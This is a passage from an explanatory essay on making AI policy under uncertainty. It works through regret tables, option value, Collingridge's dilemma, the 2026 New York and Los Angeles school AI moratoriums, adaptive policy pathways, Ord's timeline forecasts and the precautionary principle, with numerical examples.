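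A critic may reply that real monitoring would require licences and long delays, so that in the good future it would yield only 20 instead of 80, and its regret there would rise to 80. The largest regrets would then be 70, 60 and 80, and slowing down would have the smallest. Monitoring does better than slowing down only if it yields more than 40 in the good future. The government and its critic can now see that they disagree about how much of AI's benefit would survive the monitoring. The table doesn't settle that question, but they could look for evidence on it, for instance from the effects of licensing on medicines or aircraft.

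More strangely, an option that nobody would choose can change which plan the rule picks. If the government accepts the critic's figure and removes monitoring from the list, the best result in the bad future becomes −40, and speeding up and slowing down tie, each with a largest regret of 60. If it puts monitoring back, slowing down wins, even though monitoring itself loses. An official who wanted to slow AI down could therefore help that plan by adding monitoring to the list.

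Lempert and colleagues list other faults in the rule. It can give too much influence to very unlikely disasters, it ignores how many people hold each view, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures. The researchers therefore use regret to search for weaknesses in a plan and leave the final choice to people.

### Scenarios for AI

The economist Anton Korinek set out three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023). In one, AI develops much like earlier technologies, and wages keep rising with output. In the other two, AI becomes able to do everything people can, within twenty years in one and within five in the other. Output then grows much faster, but wages eventually collapse because machines can do the same work more cheaply. In a formal model, Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) traced this difference to whether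 the complexity of human tasks has a limit. If it has none and automation is slow enough, some work always remains for people and wages can rise forever.

Such scenarios can reveal a weakness in an existing policy. Suppose a country's output is 100 units, of which 60 are wages, and the government taxes wages at 30%, raising 18. If output triples but wages fall to 30, the same tax raises only 9, just when more people need help. An 18% tax on all income would raise 18 in the first case and 54 in the second. The broader tax looks better across these two scenarios, though that could change if owners of capital moved their money abroad to avoid it.

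RAND's April 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends funding things that would be useful in every scenario. Its examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international cooperation. It separates these from policies that make sense only on a particular timetable, such as strict safety rules that assume very powerful AI is close. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised their work.

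The report also describes the harms of preparing too much. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply with them, hold back useful defences, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. A disaster that a government failed to prepare for would be obvious to everyone, so officials may give too little weight to the harms of caution. The opposite danger is that very powerful AI arrives within a few years, before many of the recommended preparations are ready.

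Most of this advice concerns uncertainty about dates, and a plan that works across a range of dates may still fail if the change goes in a different direction or is judged by different values. A skilled testing office would be useful whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but it might not be useful under every kind of government or economy. The report also treats American leadership in AI as a goal, and people in other countries might judge the same investments differently.

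### Starting from different values

Techno-moral scenarios allow for values that change over time, but a government also has to deal with people who hold different values now. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose a "vector field" approach. They ask how the special conditions created by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should change a person's priorities, whatever they were to begin with. In physics, a vector field assigns an arrow to each point in space. Here each point is a political or moral position, and its arrow shows which way the new conditions should move it.

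Economic equality is one of their examples. Suppose three people think equality deserves a weight of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If AI could leave most people without wages, each might have reason to raise that weight by 1, to 3, 6 and 9. They would then agree that equality deserves more weight than before, while still disagreeing about how much it matters.

Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to several aims. They argue, for instance, that avoiding an international race deserves more weight than usual if the race could end in catastrophe. They exclude changes that people would not want everyone to make. For example, two rivals might each gain a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want everyone to attack more.

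They accept that the approach is useful only if the new conditions affect different positions in similar ways. If each ideology needed its own adjustment, the method would produce only a long list. A further difficulty is that people whose views move in the same direction can still disagree about policy. If present policy gives equality a weight of 5, the person who has moved from 2 to 3 still wants less than that, while the person who has moved from 8 to 9 wants even more than before. They would vote on opposite sides of a proposal to raise the weight to 6. The approach identifies improvements that everyone can accept only where present policy is already below what each person wants, as it may be for preventing accidents that would harm them all.

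### Measures said to be good in every future

Monitoring AI, training officials to understand it and strengthening public institutions appear on many lists of measures that are good whatever happens. Caution is still warranted, because a measure that seems harmless can do harm in some futures. In Lima, a desert city, one of the proposed reservoirs reduced the total water supply in drier futures, because it held back river water that a treatment plant could have used immediately.

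Monitoring could do harm by giving false reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. If nobody tests it, its developer releases it cautiously, and a dangerous system does 20 units of harm. If it passes an official test, the developer releases it widely, and a dangerous system does 100 units. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units. With a test that catches 70% of dangerous systems and keeps them from being released, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 units. The test reduces expected harm only if it catches more than 80% of dangerous systems.

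Publishing measurements of AI progress might also speed up that progress. RAND's report gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Companies then used it as a target because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A public index of AI capabilities could have the same effect on companies that are already racing.

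A capable state can also use its abilities against its own people. An office that can see how everyone uses AI could look for dangerous experiments or critics of the government. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that preventing a catastrophe might justify a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world. That power would also help the actor lock in its own rule.

The regret table can include this danger as a fourth future, in which AI works well but the government uses its monitoring against its opponents. Suppose speeding up then yields 50, slowing down 40, and monitoring −40. With the original figures for the other futures, monitoring has a largest regret of 90, and slowing down has the smallest, at 60. The rule therefore favors slowing down, even if the fourth future has only a one in a million chance. If the first three futures are equally likely, monitoring still has the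 highest expected value unless the fourth is more than about 17% likely. This is a good reason to consider the odds, as in Lempert's method, before rejecting a plan that fails in one future.

The government could also revise the plan to let inspectors test AI systems but deny them any record of who uses those systems for what. Suppose this makes monitoring slightly less effective in the bad future, where it now yields −35, but much less dangerous in the fourth, where it now yields 10. Its largest regret falls to 40, compared with 65 for speeding up and 60 for slowing down, so it is again the best plan by this measure. The next step would be to look for futures in which a government could remove the limits on inspectors.

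## Waiting, reversible steps and learning

A government that can't tell whether a step will help or harm may do better to put it off until it knows more. Economists first worked out this argument for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied when to develop a wilderness whose future value is unknown, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, so waiting a year preserves the choice between the two.

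### What the chance to learn is worth

Suppose an irreversible step will be worth either +60 or −50 units, with equal chance, and that delaying it for a year loses 5 units.

- Taking the step now is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 50 = 5 on average.
- If a year's wait will reveal which it is, the government can take the step only if it is good. Waiting is then worth ½ × 60 − 5 = 25.
- If a year's wait will reveal nothing, the step will still be worth 5 on average next year, and the cost of waiting reduces that to 0.

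Waiting is therefore the best choice only if evidence will arrive. A government that waits for evidence still collects the gain in the good case and avoids the loss in the bad one. Avoiding the loss is worth ½ × 50 = 25, which exceeds the 5 lost by waiting. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since all the figures are plain averages.

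Economists use "option value" for two quantities, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, which the OECD calls quasi-option value, is the value of the information that a delay brings. Here it is the value of waiting with evidence minus the value of waiting without it, 25 − 0 = 25. The version common in finance is the net advantage of waiting over deciding now, 25 − 5 = 20.

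The chance to learn can settle whether to take a step even when people can't agree on how likely it is to be good. Let p be a person's credence that the step is good.

| Choice | Average value | Best if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 | Below about 8% |
| Wait for the evidence, then decide | 60p − 5 | Between about 8% and 90% |
| Act now | 110p − 50 | Above 90% |

Someone with an imprecise credence, ranging from 30% to 60%, can't say whether acting now is better than refusing, because the value of acting now ranges from −17 to +16. But waiting is better than either option at every credence from 30% to 60%.

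Real evidence is rarely conclusive. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, the government will take a good step with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 − 5 = 14. A study that is right less than about 64% of the time isn't worth waiting for.

Acting now also looks better if people can undo the step. Suppose they could discover a mistake quickly and reverse it after losing 8 units instead of 50. Acting now would then be worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 8 = 26, slightly more than waiting.

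### When delay is irreversible

The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it is meant to prevent. Delay can also do permanent harm. Suppose the step is introducing an AI system that may detect a cancer early enough to treat it. If the system works, some patients will die during a year's wait, and the gain will fall from 60 to 15. Waiting is then worth ½ × 15 − 5 = 2.5, so it is better to act now.

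A rival can have the same effect. If a year's delay gives a competitor a 75% chance of taking the whole gain for good, waiting is worth ½ × 0.25 × 60 − 5 = 2.5 again. With these numbers, waiting for evidence is the better choice only if more than a third of the possible gain remains after the delay. Cowen argues for going ahead with AI partly because he fears that China will otherwise take the lead. Anyone who makes this argument needs to show that the lead would last, because the loss would be only temporary if the slower country could regain the lead within a year or two.

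### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Waiting does no good if the evidence comes only from using the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs keep changing, and that their effects become clear only once people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life. This creates Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn a technology's effects only once they can no longer easily change it.

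Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have redesigned the car, but nobody could have predicted the effects of leaded petrol or mass car ownership. By the time those effects were clear, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover "quickly and cheaply" and correct at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers often overlook his other advice, which was to keep several technologies available, choose options with low fixed costs, and build many small units instead of a few large ones. He also warned that competition can make a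 technology harder to correct, because rivals race to improve the same design and stop exploring others.

A small trial follows this advice. Suppose a government tries the step from the first example on a tenth of the population and learns within a year whether it is good. If it is, the government extends it to everyone, and the total gain is 60. If it isn't, the loss is only 5. Delaying the step for the other nine tenths costs 4.5, so the trial is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 5 − 4.5 = 23. This is much better than acting at once (5) or waiting without learning anything (0).

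Croy objects that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had denied that such predictions were possible. Suppose a school district can license an AI system for ten years at 10 units a year, or renew the license each year at 12. A good system is worth 15 units a year and a bad one is worth nothing, and the district can tell which it has after a year.

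| Contract | If the system is good | If the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | +50 | −100 |
| Renewed each year | +30 | −12 |

The yearly contract has the higher expected value unless the system has more than about an 81% chance of being good. Croy is right that the district needs some idea of the odds, but it only has to judge whether they are above or below 81%. He also argues that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. His own proposal, more modest than Collingridge's, is that some of the versions of a technology under development should be easy to correct.

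### Limits on AI in American schools

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States chose to wait. New York City barred nearly 600,000 students, those up to eighth grade, from using generative AI for one school year (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*). Up to 50,000 high school students may take part in five supervised pilots, and a coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts will assess the results and recommend what to do next. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on AI use on the district's own devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes both policies.

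The case for waiting depends on how much the districts will learn. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do their work, though neither use helped consistently.

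Evidence is arriving quickly. The number of strong studies rose from 20 to 52 between the March and November reviews, and at that rate about forty more will appear in a year. In January, the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, and they showed that unguided use of AI harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, which had made him somewhat more optimistic (Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*).

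But much of this evidence doesn't apply to the children who have to wait. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and the follow-up tests that found lasting gains in the United States came no more than a week later. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects also vary with a child's age. New York's pilots with teenagers may therefore reveal little about eight-year-olds. A year is probably long enough to learn which tools help older students in the short run, but not how growing up with AI affects people.

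Some research may add nothing to what we know. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. If such studies would come out positive whether or not AI helped, reading 39 of them would not help us learn whether it does.

New York could produce better evidence itself. One Taiwanese trial of an AI tutor found an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need about 700 students with the tool and 700 without it, or more if they assign whole classes. The pilots are easily large enough, but the city's announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, and campaigners complain that the policy has no metrics for evaluating tools. Los Angeles has barred every student, so it will have to rely mainly on evidence from elsewhere.

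The districts may also find it hard to stop or restart student use of AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes the Stanford education professor Victor Lee, who thinks it may be impossible to switch off generative AI for a whole school because search engines, slide software and translation tools now include it. Google plans to give schools an on/off switch, according to *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026), but that would help only with Google's products. Both cities banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and began to ease the bans within months. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if they lift the new limits, so a temporary pause could become entrenched, as a technology can.

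New York still allows teachers to use AI to plan lessons. Croy argued in 1996 that computer systems that advise teachers are easier to correct than systems that replace their judgment. But in a Turkish trial in the Stanford review, students became less motivated when their teachers had a general AI tool. The teachers mostly used it to generate materials, which they accepted with little revision. A person in charge can correct an AI system's mistakes, but only by checking its work.

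### Adaptive pathways

A plan can also specify in advance what would change it. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues describe one method, developed for water management in the Netherlands, in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners first estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop working. They then choose signposts, which are indicators to monitor, and triggers, the values at which they will start the next step. They prepare that step beforehand, for instance by reserving land for it.

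The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a flood barrier will fail once the sea has risen 50 cm, the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to build, work must start when the rise reaches 30 cm. If the rise speeds up to 1.5 cm a year, work must start at 20 cm.

The Environment Agency manages London's flood defences this way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, put off the choice between improving the Thames Barrier and building a new one. The agency monitors the sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the river walls in central London from 2065 to 2050. It could do this without starting again because the plan already included the higher walls.

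A government could draft something similar for AI. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| Signpost | What it reveals | Trigger | Prepared next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | Size | One month of skilled work | Require safety tests before release |
| Share of workers who use AI every week | Size | 60% | Measure wages every month |
| Earnings of people who lose jobs to AI, compared with similar workers | Direction | 10% lower after two years | Start paying wage insurance |
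| Pupils' scores on tests without AI, compared with pupils who don't use it | Direction | Lower two years running | Withdraw tools that write answers |
| Deaths after AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with ordinary diagnosis | Direction | Lower two years running | Extend the system to more hospitals |

The first two signposts would rise in both a good future and a bad one, as would AI companies' revenue, electricity use and output per worker. An indicator of direction has to measure something people value for its own sake, or something closely tied to it, and compare it with what would have happened without AI. Even then, it covers only part of the net effect.

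Triggers can also go off by accident. If each of ten indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Requiring the same result two years running reduces that chance to about 2.5%, if errors in different years are independent, but delays the response by a year.

That delay matters more for AI than for rivers. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years a law might take to pass. A government that wanted the law in force before AI could complete a task of about 2,000 hours, or a year's work, would have to start when AI could complete a 20-hour task. METR's latest figure is already up to 27 hours, so if the trend continues, that trigger has probably passed.

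### Acting before the date is known

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their probabilities across a wide range of dates. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. Even people known for expecting this soon have wide ranges. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will do so by then, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

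Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that outcome credible. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible, so he thinks we would lose a lot by waiting and learn almost nothing.

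He recommends a portfolio of work that includes preparations for both early and late arrival of AI, but leans towards early arrival more than the probabilities alone suggest, because the world will be less prepared if AI comes soon. Suppose a foundation has 100 units to spend, and early arrival has a 30% chance. Each kind of preparation achieves the square root of what the foundation spends on it, so each extra unit does less good. Preparing for early arrival, if it is needed, is worth twice as much as preparing for late arrival.

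- Spending everything on late arrival is worth 0.7 × √100 = 7.
- Spending everything on early arrival is worth 0.3 × 2 × √100 = 6.
- Spending 42 on early arrival and 58 on late arrival is worth 0.6 × √42 + 0.7 × √58 ≈ 9.2, which is the most the foundation can achieve.

Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people who already work on AI's risks may neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field. A book, for example, might take five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

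Uncertainty about whether AI's net effect will be good or bad is harder to hedge than uncertainty about when AI will arrive. A foundation can prepare for both early and late arrival, but if it spent half its money on speeding AI up and half on slowing it down, the two halves might cancel out. It would do better to fund work that is useful whether the effect is good or bad, such as finding out sooner which it will be.

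### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence of harm. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

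The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation and inaction both carry risks, so the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids both and gives no guidance. In practice, he thinks, people apply it only to the risks they happen to notice. Suppose an AI system for emergency departments would prevent 40 deaths a year and cause 10. An official who counts only the deaths the system would cause will reject it, and 30 more people will die each year than if the hospitals had used it.

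This is a strong objection to the strict version but a much weaker one to the Rio version, which requires measures to be cost-effective and so allows the benefits lost by taking them to be counted. New York's policy partly accounts for the harms of not acting by exempting assistive technology for students with disabilities. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting only the benefits that a delay would postpone.

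Expected value favors waiting when the possible harm is permanent and evidence is on its way. If a step has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 10,000 units, a delay that reveals the danger in time is worth 100 units, whatever the size of the possible gain, as long as the gain will still be available afterwards. A delay that reveals nothing only postpones the same gamble, so the value of a pause in AI development would depend heavily on what researchers did during it. In the first example, a government that would otherwise learn nothing by waiting should be willing to give up as many as 20 units for a test that settled the question within the year.
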